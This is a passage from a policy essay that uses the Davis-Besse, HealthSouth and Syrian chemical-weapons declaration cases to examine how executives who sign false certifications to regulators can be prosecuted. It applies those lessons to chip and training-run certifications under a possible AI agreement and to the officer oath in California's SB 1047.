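At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, company staff had to describe their own past inspections under oath or affirmation. The reactor's lid was steel, 6.5 inches (165 mm) thick, with 69 nozzles through which control rods entered. The cooling water contained boric acid, which corrodes that kind of steel if the water leaks.

In 2001 a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles, which could have caused a nozzle to blow out of the lid. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked other plants what their inspections over the previous four years had covered. It wanted plants at high risk to shut down for a full inspection by 31 December. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until the plant's April 2002 refuelling, because an early shutdown would waste fuel and disrupt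 later schedules.

FirstEnergy sent the NRC a series of letters that autumn. Judge Julia Smith Gibbons describes them in her opinion for a federal appeals court, which lawyers for the NRC (2010) attached to a filing of their own. In October the company reported how many of the 69 nozzles its staff had viewed at each inspection. Melvin Holmberg, an expert witness for the prosecution, later went through the videotapes of those inspections and counted the nozzles himself:

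| Inspection | Viewed, according to FirstEnergy | Visible on the tapes | Visible well enough for the examination the NRC wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

FirstEnergy had claimed only to have "viewed" the nozzles, so the fair comparison is with the middle column of counts. Two honest people might disagree over whether a camera had shown 43 nozzles or 50, but they would be unlikely to disagree over 23 and 45. The 1996 figure mattered most because FirstEnergy used it to calculate that no crack could have started before May 1996, and that even the worst crack would take seven and a half years to become unsafe, which put the danger in late 2003. If staff had not seen all those nozzles in 1996, nobody could say when a crack might have started.

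The NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002. The inspection that followed found five cracked nozzles and a football-sized hole in the lid. Acid had eaten through the steel and left only a stainless lining, 0.24 to 0.38 inches (6 to 10 mm) thick. Staff discovered the hole by chance when a nozzle moved.

The tapes were better evidence that the letters were false than the hole that made the case famous. They already existed when the company wrote the letters, and anyone who signed could have watched them and seen, without knowing about the hole, that boric acid had blocked the camera's view.

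### The green sheet

Each letter circulated within FirstEnergy under a cover page called a green sheet, which listed the employees who had contributed to the letter or reviewed it. Each of them signed and dated the sheet. In January 2006, a grand jury indicted Rodney Cook, a contractor who had coordinated the company's replies to the NRC, and two people who had worked on the letters at the plant. David Geisen managed design engineering, and Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer, had been in charge of cleaning the lid in 2000.

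Geisen signed the green sheet for the first letter on 28 August 2001, then signed again two days later on behalf of his boss, Steve Moffitt. Geisen argued that he had not drafted the letter, only approved it after the other reviewers had finished. He said he would have checked that the design passages sounded right and that the appropriate members of his staff had signed. Many managers approve documents this way, and the signature could not prove that he knew more.

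Prosecutors had to show what else Geisen had read. In 2000 Siemaszko had barred the plant from restarting until someone dealt with the acid deposits. Geisen lifted the restriction on the grounds that staff would clean the lid first, but they never finished. In June 2001 he approved a memorandum acknowledging that deposits had got in the way of the 2000 inspection. On 11 August, while colleagues were drafting the first letter, an engineer, Prasoon Goyal, emailed Geisen and others that staff could not clean the lid through the existing openings and that Siemaszko wanted to cut three large holes.

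Successive drafts showed that people had noticed the problem. Siemaszko first wrote that 95% of the nozzles had been inspected in 2000. Goyal doubted it, so Siemaszko changed the figure to "majority". Cook asked what "majority" meant, and Siemaszko said 90%. Goyal objected again. The final letter still assured the NRC that the narrow gap above the lid "does not impede visual inspection". Goyal was uncomfortable with the letter but signed the green sheet. The drafts are good evidence against the people who exchanged them but prove very little against a manager who saw only the final version.

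The strongest charge against Geisen concerned captions he had written himself. On 30 October 2001 FirstEnergy sent the NRC photographs of the lid with his captions, which called them "representative". The photographs showed far less acid than the tapes did. In one caption he claimed that somebody had "verified" that a pile of deposits was not wet or active, although he had asked none of the engineers involved while writing it. He testified that he had not reviewed the tapes by then, but an NRC investigator had notes of a 2002 interview in which Geisen said he had watched them in August 2001. On 8 November 2001 Geisen showed NRC staff parts of the earlier tapes. One of them testified that he did not bother to show them the 2000 tape because it was "even worse".

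In October 2007 a jury convicted Geisen on three of five counts and acquitted Cook. The trial judge called it a close case. The jury did not convict Geisen over the 17 October letter, even though it contained the same table of nozzles as a later letter that they did convict him over. The judge sentenced Geisen to three years' probation, a $7,500 fine and, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008), four months of home confinement. Another jury convicted Siemaszko in 2008, and he also received probation.

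### Deliberate ignorance

People who suspect that a statement is false can choose not to check it and later say truthfully that they did not know. American courts therefore treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge. The judge in Geisen's trial told the jury that it could convict him on this basis only if he had been aware of a high probability that the submissions were false or hid important facts, and that carelessness, negligence or foolishness was not enough.

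Prosecutors could therefore argue to the jury that Geisen had either watched the tapes in August and lied about them or, as he testified, had not reviewed them and had vouched for them anyway. His lawyers replied that the same evidence could not prove both that he knew and that he didn't. In a brief published by the defence lawyers' association NACDL, they also argued that a wish to help one's employer is a motive in virtually every case of this kind. They warned that because there was plenty of evidence that Geisen had been a negligent manager, the instruction could lead jurors to convict him for negligence.

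Before the appeal, his law firm had made the point more generally. Miller & Chevalier (2008) imagined a chief executive who admits receiving warning emails but denies knowing that a submission to the government was false. The firm argued that the executive should be liable for deliberate ignorance only if he intentionally avoided the facts to have a defence.

Gibbons upheld the conviction in July 2010. She ruled that the instruction was harmless in any case, because the jury had enough evidence that Geisen actually knew. She also found sufficient evidence that he had chosen not to inform himself. On 11 October 2001, for example, Geisen and other managers had shown the NRC a slide claiming that the tapes proved every nozzle free of a certain kind of deposit. Geisen had compiled the information for the slide before Siemaszko finished his table of what the tapes showed. The Department of Justice's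 *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2010) defended the instruction on similar grounds, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The slide is persuasive evidence because Geisen was reporting the result of a review that was still under way. He may have failed to consult anyone about the captions simply because he was in a hurry. The jury did not have to say which account it accepted, so nobody knows whether it thought he had lied or had deliberately avoided learning the truth.

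That uncertainty mattered when Geisen challenged his ban from the nuclear industry before an NRC board. He was one of four former employees the NRC had barred for misleading it, a penalty reported in EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry* (2006). The agency's rule on deliberate misconduct covered only people who actually knew that a statement was false, so the jury's verdict did not settle the question. The board ruled in his favour in 2009, and the NRC's commissioners upheld its decision in August 2010, six weeks after Gibbons had upheld his conviction. A criminal court thus found Geisen guilty of deceiving the NRC, while the NRC's own tribunal cleared him under a lower standard of proof. In 2014 the NRC proposed adding deliberate ignorance to its rule, but NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) confirms that it dropped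 the idea. An AI agreement that allowed both prosecution and a professional ban should use one definition of knowledge for both.

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court set out a two-part test for willful blindness. A person must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An executive who leaves a long report unread would probably not meet the second condition, but one who tells staff to stop sending such reports would.

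German law reaches further, because a person who recognises a result as possible and accepts it can be guilty of an intentional crime. Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive, confessed on that basis in 2023, and a Munich court gave him a suspended sentence. Such a rule makes it easier to convict senior people, but it could deter cautious executives from signing anything about a computing system that nobody fully understands. Requiring executives to certify which records they examined and whom they asked, as American water-pollution permits partly do, would avoid much of the argument about what was in their minds.

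### HealthSouth and the Sarbanes-Oxley certification

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of every company listed in the United States to certify its financial reports. Under section 302, the first of the Act's two certification provisions, both executives certify that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They also accept responsibility for internal controls that bring important information to them, and certify that they have told the auditors about any fraud involving management.

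Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. It requires the executives to certify that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. Anyone who does so knowing that this is untrue faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the act is wilful. Others can check whether the certification is true, as they could with a certification that no training run exceeded a set limit. What the executive knew matters only in deciding whether a false certification is a crime.

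Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under this law. He had founded and run HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation and surgery centres. For years the company filled the gap between its real earnings and Wall Street's expectations with false accounting entries. Staff kept many of the entries small enough to escape the auditors' checks. The fraud came to about $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five who had served as finance chief.

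The five testified that Scrushy had known about the fraud. One of them, Weston Smith, told the jury that he balked at signing the new certification in August 2002 until his colleagues talked him into it. Smith went to the authorities the following March. Another of the five, William Owens, then secretly recorded his conversations with Scrushy for the FBI.

On 28 June 2005 the jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 counts. Jurors don't have to give reasons, but the prosecution's case had plain weaknesses. Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, which he did not deny, but little in writing connected him to the false entries. The finance chiefs admitted lying to auditors and investors for years and hoped for lighter sentences in return for their testimony. The defence argued that they had deceived Scrushy as well. On the recordings he discussed the company's financial problems,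 but never admitted the fraud plainly enough to rule out an innocent meaning.

All five witnesses had the same reason to blame Scrushy. A single email from 2001 in which a finance chief told him the true earnings might have been stronger evidence than all their testimony, because the finance chief would have written it before any deal was on offer. In 2009 an Alabama judge, hearing a shareholders' lawsuit without a jury, found that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Because the case was civil, the shareholders only had to show that he had more likely than not taken part.

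### Signatures further down

Many companies responded to Sarbanes-Oxley with sub-certifications. Before the chief executive signs, division heads sign similar statements about their own figures, and their subordinates may do the same. The Act does not require this, but it gives executives some basis for their own certifications. FirstEnergy's green sheet was an earlier and cruder version. Its main defect as evidence was that each person signed for a whole letter, so Geisen could argue that he had answered for only part of it.

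Sub-certifications can protect the person at the top as easily as they can incriminate him. Suppose an AI developer has six data centres and the head of each certifies that its chip records are complete. If one of them has lied, the chief executive can say that he relied on their six signed certifications. But if one head writes that he cannot account for 96 chips, and the chief executive then certifies the combined register as complete, he will have to explain the written warning. An investigator would want to know whether he read it and, if someone replaced it with one that didn't mention the missing chips, who asked for the change.

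The form should therefore have a space for doubts and require the chief executive to initial each one. Goyal had to choose between signing a letter he thought misleading and refusing to sign. If he could have signed with a note that acid had hidden many of the nozzles, Geisen would have had to sign below it. However, nervous managers could qualify everything and produce more paper than anyone can read. Limiting the notes to specific figures that the signatory disputes or cannot verify would help.

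Companies should keep the drafts and messages as well. Volkswagen's engineers deleted theirs because no order to preserve them came until September 2015, about 18 months after the company learned of the road tests. An AI agreement could require companies to preserve such records from the moment the inspectorate asks about a discrepancy.

### Who takes the blame

Critics of personal liability argue that it tends to fall on middle-ranking staff, who write the emails and attend the meetings, while their superiors give oral instructions and set targets. Volkswagen's agreement with American prosecutors supports them, since the "supervisors" it describes were all below the company's management board. *Automobilwoche*, a German trade newspaper, reports that the four managers convicted in 2025 saw themselves as scapegoats and would probably appeal. The most senior of them, a former head of development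 for the Volkswagen brand, received the shortest sentence, 15 months suspended. Schmidt told his American judge that he had followed a script approved by management and that he felt the company had misused him.

According to Geisen, the vice-president of the Davis-Besse plant was "very upset" when the NRC pressed for an early shutdown, but prosecutors charged people below him. Moffitt, for whom Geisen had signed, and Goyal, who had objected to the drafts, both negotiated with prosecutors and testified for them. Siemaszko, who had tried to keep the plant shut until the lid was clean, lost his job and was later convicted. FirstEnergy admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements. The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) announced that the department would postpone prosecuting the company in return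 for the payment. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Since When Do Nuclear Companies Get Deferred Prosecution Agreements?* (2006) objected to such lenient treatment for lying about nuclear safety.

Prosecutors often have to make deals with some participants to convict others, but the deals can give a jury a distorted picture. Judge Gilbert Merritt, who dissented in part from Gibbons's ruling, would have given Geisen a new trial for this reason. The jury heard that four prosecution witnesses had negotiated over possible charges, but not that Geisen had turned down an offer to defer his own prosecution, a refusal that might have suggested he believed he was innocent.

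Supporters of certification reply that naming a senior signatory in advance makes it harder to blame subordinates. If Volkswagen's chief executive had had to certify each year that its cars contained no software that recognised a test, he could not have said afterwards that nobody had asked him. His staff would also have had to decide what to tell him before he signed. Engineers who had raised objections in 2006 would have had another chance to object, and anyone who kept the truth from him would have been deceiving him as well as the regulator.

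HealthSouth shows how limited that effect can be. Scrushy was the senior signatory, yet he was acquitted while people who had worked for him went to prison. But the requirement to sign put pressure on Smith, who went to the authorities and helped expose the fraud. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to the finance chief is the head of computing, who sees the chip records and can tell whether the chief executive's statement matches them. An agreement requiring both to sign would at least give the head of computing a personal reason to speak up before the statement reached the inspectors.

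## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the path from inspectors to a criminal court

Volkswagen, FirstEnergy and HealthSouth gave false information to American authorities, so American prosecutors could bring charges directly. Under an international agreement, inspectors who cannot charge anyone may be the first to notice a false statement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for international inspections and requires governments to make what it bans a crime. Syria made a false declaration under it in 2013, and the government responsible fell in 2024. Prosecutors have since charged former officials over chemical attacks, but nobody is known to have been charged over the declaration.

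### From a chemical plant to The Hague

The convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, so companies may handle them but have to report what they make, use and trade. They report to a national authority, which every member government has to set up. The national authority sends the state's declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors visit plants to check it.

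Under Article VII, each state must also prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, and must back the prohibition with criminal penalties that extend to its citizens abroad. The article does not mention false reports, so a government can comply by making the production of nerve gas a crime while treating a company's false report as a minor regulatory matter. An AI agreement that relied on certifications would have to require governments to make knowingly false certification a crime.

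Reporting in two stages can also obscure whose figure is wrong. Suppose three plants report producing 40, 55 and 25 tonnes of a chemical, and the national authority declares a total of 120 tonnes. If inspectors conclude that the real total was 130 tonnes, the state's declaration is wrong, but nobody at the plants signed that total. A prosecutor would need the original reports to find out which plant had left out 10 tonnes.

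### What American law punishes

The United States carries out the convention through an act of 1998. The State Department is the national authority, and the Commerce Department writes the reporting rules for companies. The U.S. Code contains these maximum penalties, though the government has since raised the civil ones for inflation:

| Wilful conduct | Civil penalty | Prison |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing entry, or delaying or obstructing an inspection | $25,000 for each day | 1 year |
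| Failing to keep records, submit a report or give access to records | $5,000 for each violation | 1 year |

A company that kept inspectors out for ten days could owe $250,000. An American official who knowingly leaks a company's confidential data can go to prison for five years, so the act punishes leaking much more heavily than underreporting.

Neither offence clearly covers a false report filed on time. A prosecutor could argue that a false report was not submitted "in accordance with" the rules, much as prosecutors argued over the word "maintain" in the oil record book cases. The general false-statement law, section 1001, is easier to use. It applies because companies file with a federal department, and it carries a maximum of five years. An executive who lies in a report therefore risks more than one who refuses to send it, which is sensible because a missing report at least alerts the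 authorities.

A prosecutor would also have to check that the company had a duty to report the chemical. Companies need not report a substance that contains less than 10% of a chemical in the convention's second category, measured by weight or by volume, whichever gives the lower figure. If inspectors find a tank whose contents are 12% such a chemical by weight but 9% by volume, the company was entitled to leave it out. An AI law with a computing threshold would lead to similar arguments unless it specified how to count the computing.

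American law lets inspectors see little that would show who knew about a false report. Inspections do not cover personnel, research or financial data unless the convention requires it. The owner can also refuse entry for any reason, and the government then needs a warrant. For a routine visit, a judge can issue an administrative warrant on proof that the site is subject to inspection and was chosen properly. A challenge inspection, which another state requests because it suspects a violation, requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Investigators who want an executive's emails would need a separate warrant.

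Except at the government's own weapons-destruction plants, the act requires an FBI agent to accompany every visit and bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from doing so. An executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code also requires agencies to refer an investigation to the FBI if it reveals a possible chemical weapons offence. The FBI must then tell the agency what action it takes. The order does not require agencies to refer a false report that reveals no weapon.

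The best-known prosecution under the act was that of Carol Anne Bond, a laboratory worker in Pennsylvania, and it did not involve inspectors. Bond spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was expecting a child by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it doubted that Congress had meant a law about weapons of war to cover a local assault. Legislators who copy a treaty's broad definitions into a criminal law risk the same result, so an AI statute should describe the false statement it punishes without borrowing the treaty's wording.

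### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and a joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations worked there until September 2014 (Trapp, 2015, *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*). Other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

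All of that concerned what Syria had chosen to declare, so in 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to find out what was missing. Syria amended its declaration repeatedly, but the team kept finding gaps and contradictions. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that only 7 of the 26 issues raised since 2014 had been resolved by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. An unresolved issue, like the missing records in Iraq, did not prove that a weapon existed.

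In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to resolve the outstanding issues and declare all its remaining chemical weapons, along with the places where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the member states took away its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation (listed in OPCW 2025). President Bashar al-Assad's government still did not produce an acceptable declaration.

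Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in from March 2025. They had information about more than 100 possible sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, reported that they planned to visit them all. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 sites and repeatedly interviewed former weapons experts. At one site they found a chemical warfare agent in samples from buried, deteriorated barrels. The government handed over 34 boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more, holding over 7,500 pages, in March.

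In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several sites. The following month Syria amended its declaration. It added a production facility, two storage facilities, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and empty chemical munitions, according to a machine transcript published as the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

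The new ministers had good reason to correct the declaration, because the old government had made every omission they admitted. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* quotes the foreign minister calling it "the declaration we inherited".

The work was still unfinished in late 2026. The foreign minister acknowledged that Assad's government had hidden or destroyed records, and that nobody yet knew the full extent of the programme. In November, Syria's state news agency, SANA, reported that inspectors had just found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

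### Charges over attacks, none over the declaration

French prosecutors charged Bassam al-Hassan, a former Syrian general, on 3 December 2026 with complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Times of Israel's *France charges Syrian ex-general over chemical weapons attacks* (2026) reports that the case concerns attacks on 5 and 21 August 2013. Hassan had been a liaison between the presidency and the research centre that developed chemical weapons. Both attacks happened before Syria joined the convention, so the charges cannot concern the declaration Syria later made.

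Syria's foreign minister said in October that 18 suspects, including senior officers, were in custody over chemical attacks. A Damascus court is also trying 26 former officials, 24 in their absence. Shafaq News' *Syrian court resumes trial of Al-Assad, former officials* lists charges including war crimes, murder, torture and enforced disappearance. None of the charges reported in either country mentions a false declaration.

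Prosecutors have little reason to add a charge of making a false declaration to the OPCW. A conviction for gassing civilians would bring a far longer sentence, and to prove the false declaration they would have to establish who compiled the incomplete inventory and on whose orders. They would also need a Syrian law that made such a declaration a crime in 2013, because a new government cannot fairly punish people under a law it passed after they acted. But the declaration may still be useful in a trial over attacks. If an official helped to leave a bomb factory out of it, prosecutors could present the omission as evidence that he knew what the factory was for.

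### Getting inspectors' evidence into court

Suppose a plant manager certifies that his site holds none of a certain nerve-agent ingredient, and OPCW inspectors then find a barrel of it. To use that finding in court, a prosecutor first needs permission to see the inspectors' evidence. The convention's annex on confidentiality restricts what the OPCW may release, but it can normally release information about a state with that state's express consent, which a government prosecuting its own plant manager can give. American law also provides for the disclosure of confidential data in legal proceedings when it is relevant, with as much protection for trade secrets as the case allows.

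A foreign prosecutor may find the home state unwilling to consent. The OPCW's member states avoided this problem for Syria in 2018 by directing the organisation's staff to identify who was behind chemical attacks there and to share the information with the IIIM, a UN body that collects evidence for courts but cannot prosecute anyone itself. The IIIM's mandate covers the most serious international crimes, and few governments would accept a similar arrangement for every false company report. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) still explains the background to the 2018 decision, after several delegations had raised the organisation's role in identifying perpetrators.

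The inspector who found the barrel then has to be able to testify. OPCW inspectors have much the same immunity as diplomats, who cannot be made to give evidence. The Director-General can waive this immunity if it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the convention's work. The Director-General has reason to be cautious, because plant staff may stop answering questions once they see inspectors as prosecution witnesses. In the United States, the prosecutor could instead call the FBI agent, who has no such immunity and could describe where the barrel stood and who took the sample, but not how the laboratory analysed it.

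The prosecutor must also show that the sample in court came from that barrel and that nobody tampered with it. This requires a chain of custody, which is a record of everyone who held the sample, and seals that would reveal tampering. The chain can easily break. In Syria, inspectors took samples from the buried barrels in August 2025 and again in January 2026, and the second set contained an additional warfare agent. A defence lawyer would ask who could have reached the barrels in those five months. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported them to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. The OPCW scanned the documents it received in March and returned the originals to the Syrian authorities, so a court that wanted to examine the ink or paper would have to get them from the government.

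Disarmament can destroy evidence. The American representative told the Security Council that the munitions awaiting destruction included bombs and rockets similar to those used in the attacks of 2013 and 2017. Once a bomb has been destroyed, the defence's own expert can no longer examine it. The OPCW is therefore discussing with Syria how to preserve evidence of chemical attacks while speeding up the destruction of weapons. An AI inspectorate would face the same conflict if it ordered a company to delete a forbidden model. The inspectorate could keep a sealed copy for the court, but then the model would still exist.

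The defence will want to repeat the analysis. The convention requires at least two approved laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site, and it allows the inspected state to keep part of each sample. If each laboratory wrongly reports the chemical in 1% of clean samples, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly report it in about one clean sample in 10,000. But if an inspector used a dirty container, both laboratories will correctly detect a chemical that was never in the barrel. A third test of the same sample would repeat the error, so the defence needs the duplicate taken at the site. The duplicate belongs to the state or the company, and an accused manager may be in dispute with both. An AI agreement could give the executive who signed the certification a right to request the duplicate, or a sealed copy of the data logs. American law forbids sending OPCW samples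 to laboratories abroad, which makes them easier for an American defendant to obtain but makes it harder to convince other governments of the result.

Finally, the people who produced the evidence have to answer questions about it. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not prove a substance was cocaine with the laboratory's certificates alone, because the defendant had a right to question the analyst. Under the public records exception to the federal hearsay rule, parties to a civil case can use the findings of an official investigation, but prosecutors generally cannot use them against a criminal defendant. A routine meter reading is easier to admit because nobody made it with a trial in mind. The more an inspectorate's report reads like an accusation, the more likely an American court is to require the inspectors who wrote it to testify.

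### Whose statement it is

Courts are wary of hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that what it asserts is true. A false certification is not hearsay, because the prosecutor offers it to prove that the manager made the claim and uses the barrel to prove that the claim was untrue. If the manager later writes to the inspectors that he knew about the barrel all along, the prosecutor offers the letter as proof that he knew. American courts still admit it, because they allow a party's own statements to be used against him.

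Either document would normally be admissible against the company too, if the manager had authority to speak for it or wrote about matters within his job while he worked there. A statement by the company is harder to use against the manager. If the company's lawyer tells inspectors that the manager hid the barrel, that statement is not admissible against him unless he adopted it or some other rule applies. Volkswagen's agreed account of what its supervisors did had the same limitation. This is another reason to have a named person sign each explanation of a discrepancy.

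The prosecutor also has to prove that the signature is the manager's. If the company files online, an assistant may have submitted the form using the manager's password. A login record shows which account filed the form, but not who was at the keyboard. Requiring a separate code from the manager's own phone and sending him a copy of what he signed would make the signature much harder to deny.

### Compelled reports and interviews

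An executive who must report his company's activities may have to reveal a crime. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects a person from being forced to testify against himself, but it does not protect companies. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the head of a small company had to hand over its records even if they incriminated him. The prosecution could use the contents of the records but could not tell the jury that he had produced them.

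The Court has also allowed the government to demand records that a business must keep for an ordinary regulatory purpose. *Shapiro v. United States* (1948) involved a fruit wholesaler's sales records, kept under wartime price controls. But in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Court ruled that a gambler could refuse to register as a federal gambling tax law required. Gambling was a crime in nearly every state, and officials shared the registrations with the police.

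A duty on every large AI developer to report its chips and training runs is much closer to the first case. A form sent only to companies already under suspicion, asking each executive to list his illegal runs, would be closer to the second. The privilege would not entitle him to lie in either case. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), a union official falsely answered no when federal agents asked whether he had taken money from a company. The Court upheld his conviction under section 1001 and refused to make an exception for a simple denial of guilt. An executive who fears prosecution can decline to answer and see whether a court supports him, but signing a false answer is a new offence.

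European law draws a similar line. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), government inspectors had questioned the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness under a law that punished silence, and prosecutors read his answers to a jury. The European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair, but it held that the right against self-incrimination does not cover documents and physical samples that exist whether or not the accused cooperates. In 2002 the court rejected a complaint from a British taxpayer who had given a false statement of his assets under threat of a penalty. Prosecutors had charged him with lying in the statement, not with an earlier crime that a true answer had revealed. The case is a helpful precedent for certifications because a false certification would itself be the crime.

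Interviews after a discrepancy are riskier for a prosecutor. The British financial regulator compelled two London bankers to answer questions about the rigging of an interest rate, and American prosecutors later charged them. In *United States v. Allen* (2017), an appeals court threw out their convictions and the charges because a key prosecution witness had read the bankers' compelled answers before he testified, and the government could not prove that his testimony was unaffected. The court ruled this way even though a foreign authority had lawfully compelled the answers.

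An AI inspectorate that could force executives to talk might ruin a later American trial in the same way. It could learn how a forbidden run took place, but it would have to keep the transcripts from prosecutors and potential witnesses. If it wants evidence for a court, it would do better to ask for a voluntary statement and make clear that the executive may refuse. Governments also cannot always avoid the problem by having executives waive the privilege against self-incrimination in advance. The American act on chemical weapons forbids making a government contract or benefit conditional on a waiver of constitutional rights for purposes of the convention.

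### A government that will not prosecute

All these steps assume that a prosecutor wants to bring the case, which is unlikely if the state ordered the concealment. Even a state that only ignored the concealment might not want to damage its leading AI company. The state could also prevent inspectors from collecting the evidence. The US act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the President to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives an inspected state no such veto over a challenge inspection.

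Another country may be able to prosecute. France has jurisdiction over Hassan because one of the complainants was a French citizen, according to Arab News' *French prosecutors charge former Assad general with war crimes*. She and a Syrian rights group filed the complaint in 2021, French judges issued a warrant in 2023, and Lebanon arrested Hassan only in November 2026, 13 years after the attacks. The month before the arrest, the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR reported that an arrangement involving US authorities had allowed him to stay in Lebanon because he was allegedly willing to provide information, including about a missing American journalist. A third country may thus have its own reasons not to pursue a suspect.

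A false certification usually has no victim whose nationality could give a foreign court jurisdiction. Unless the company filed it in that court's country, as a ship presents its oil record book in port, the best remaining link is the signer's citizenship. If an AI agreement required states to punish false certifications by their citizens abroad, as Article VII does for chemical weapons offences, a French engineer who ran a data centre in a complicit state could be tried in France for signing one, but a local executive who never travelled would still be safe from prosecution.

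Immunity can also delay a foreign case. In July 2025, France's highest court annulled a warrant for Assad because he was still president when judges issued it. The judges then issued a new one. A company executive has no such immunity unless he also holds a public office that carries it.

Prosecutors have better evidence after a change of government, because investigators gain access to sites, archives and former staff. But the deadline for bringing charges may have passed. American prosecutors normally have five years to bring a false-statement charge. Under that limit, the deadline for a case over a declaration made in late 2013 would have passed in late 2018, six years before Assad fell. An AI law could pause the time limit while the government blocks inspectors, or require executives who sign a false certification to correct it for as long as they hold the job. The law would have to be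 in force before anyone signed.

A new government may also be too eager to convict its predecessors. In August 2026 a Syrian court sentenced Assad to death in his absence. Many countries refuse to extradite anyone who could face execution, so such a sentence makes it harder to bring exiled officials to trial. In the United States, a change of president might come soon enough for a prosecution. If an executive signed a false certification two years before an administration left office, the next administration would have about three years to charge him. But a president who had approved the concealment could pardon him before leaving.

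The remaining possibility is a treaty that a state would breach by refusing to investigate. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause requiring states to extradite or prosecute suspects, but the UN Convention against Torture does. A state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory must extradite him or submit his case to its prosecutors. Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, lived in Senegal for years without standing trial. Belgium sued Senegal, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Senegal had violated the torture convention by failing to pursue the case. Senegal then set up a special court with the African Union, which convicted Habré in 2016 of crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture.

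Senegal was not protecting its own policy, however. A state that ordered the violation would have more to lose by complying, and the penalties might not persuade it. Losing its vote in the OPCW did not make Assad's government correct the declaration. The organisation restored Syria's rights in July 2026 while many issues remained open, after member states had let the Council consider progress instead of waiting until every demand was met. This was a reasonable way to reward a new government for cooperating, but it made the penalty depend on politics as much as on whether the declaration was true.

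A duty to investigate is easier for an inspectorate to enforce than a duty to convict. A treaty could give the state 30 days after a referral to secure the company's records and question the signatory, and six months to file charges or explain in writing why not. Inspectors could check whether the state had taken those steps without proving what the signatory knew. A complicit government could stage an investigation and clear everyone, but it would still have to give reasons that other governments could compare with the inspectors' evidence. If the inspectorate held sealed copies of the records, a foreign prosecutor or a later government could reopen the case.

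## What AI executives sign today

As of December 2026, no known AI law requires executives to certify facts about chips or training runs under threat of prosecution. California came closest in 2024, with a bill that originally required a company officer to make statements under oath.

### The oath in SB 1047

The June 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Developers of non-exempt models would have had to certify each year to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, that they had complied with the bill's safety duties. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer would have had to sign the certification under penalty of perjury, which carries two to four years in prison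 in California.

Much of the officer's sworn certification would have been opinion. The duties included following official guidance and the industry's best practices, and not starting to train a model while an "unreasonable risk" of serious harm remained. Honest engineers could disagree about whether a company had met these duties, so a prosecutor would have had trouble proving that such a certification was false, let alone that the officer knew it was. But the certification also had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and the results of the company's tests. If a model had helped a tester design a nerve agent and the officer reported that it had failed to, a prosecutor could have used the test logs to prove the report false.

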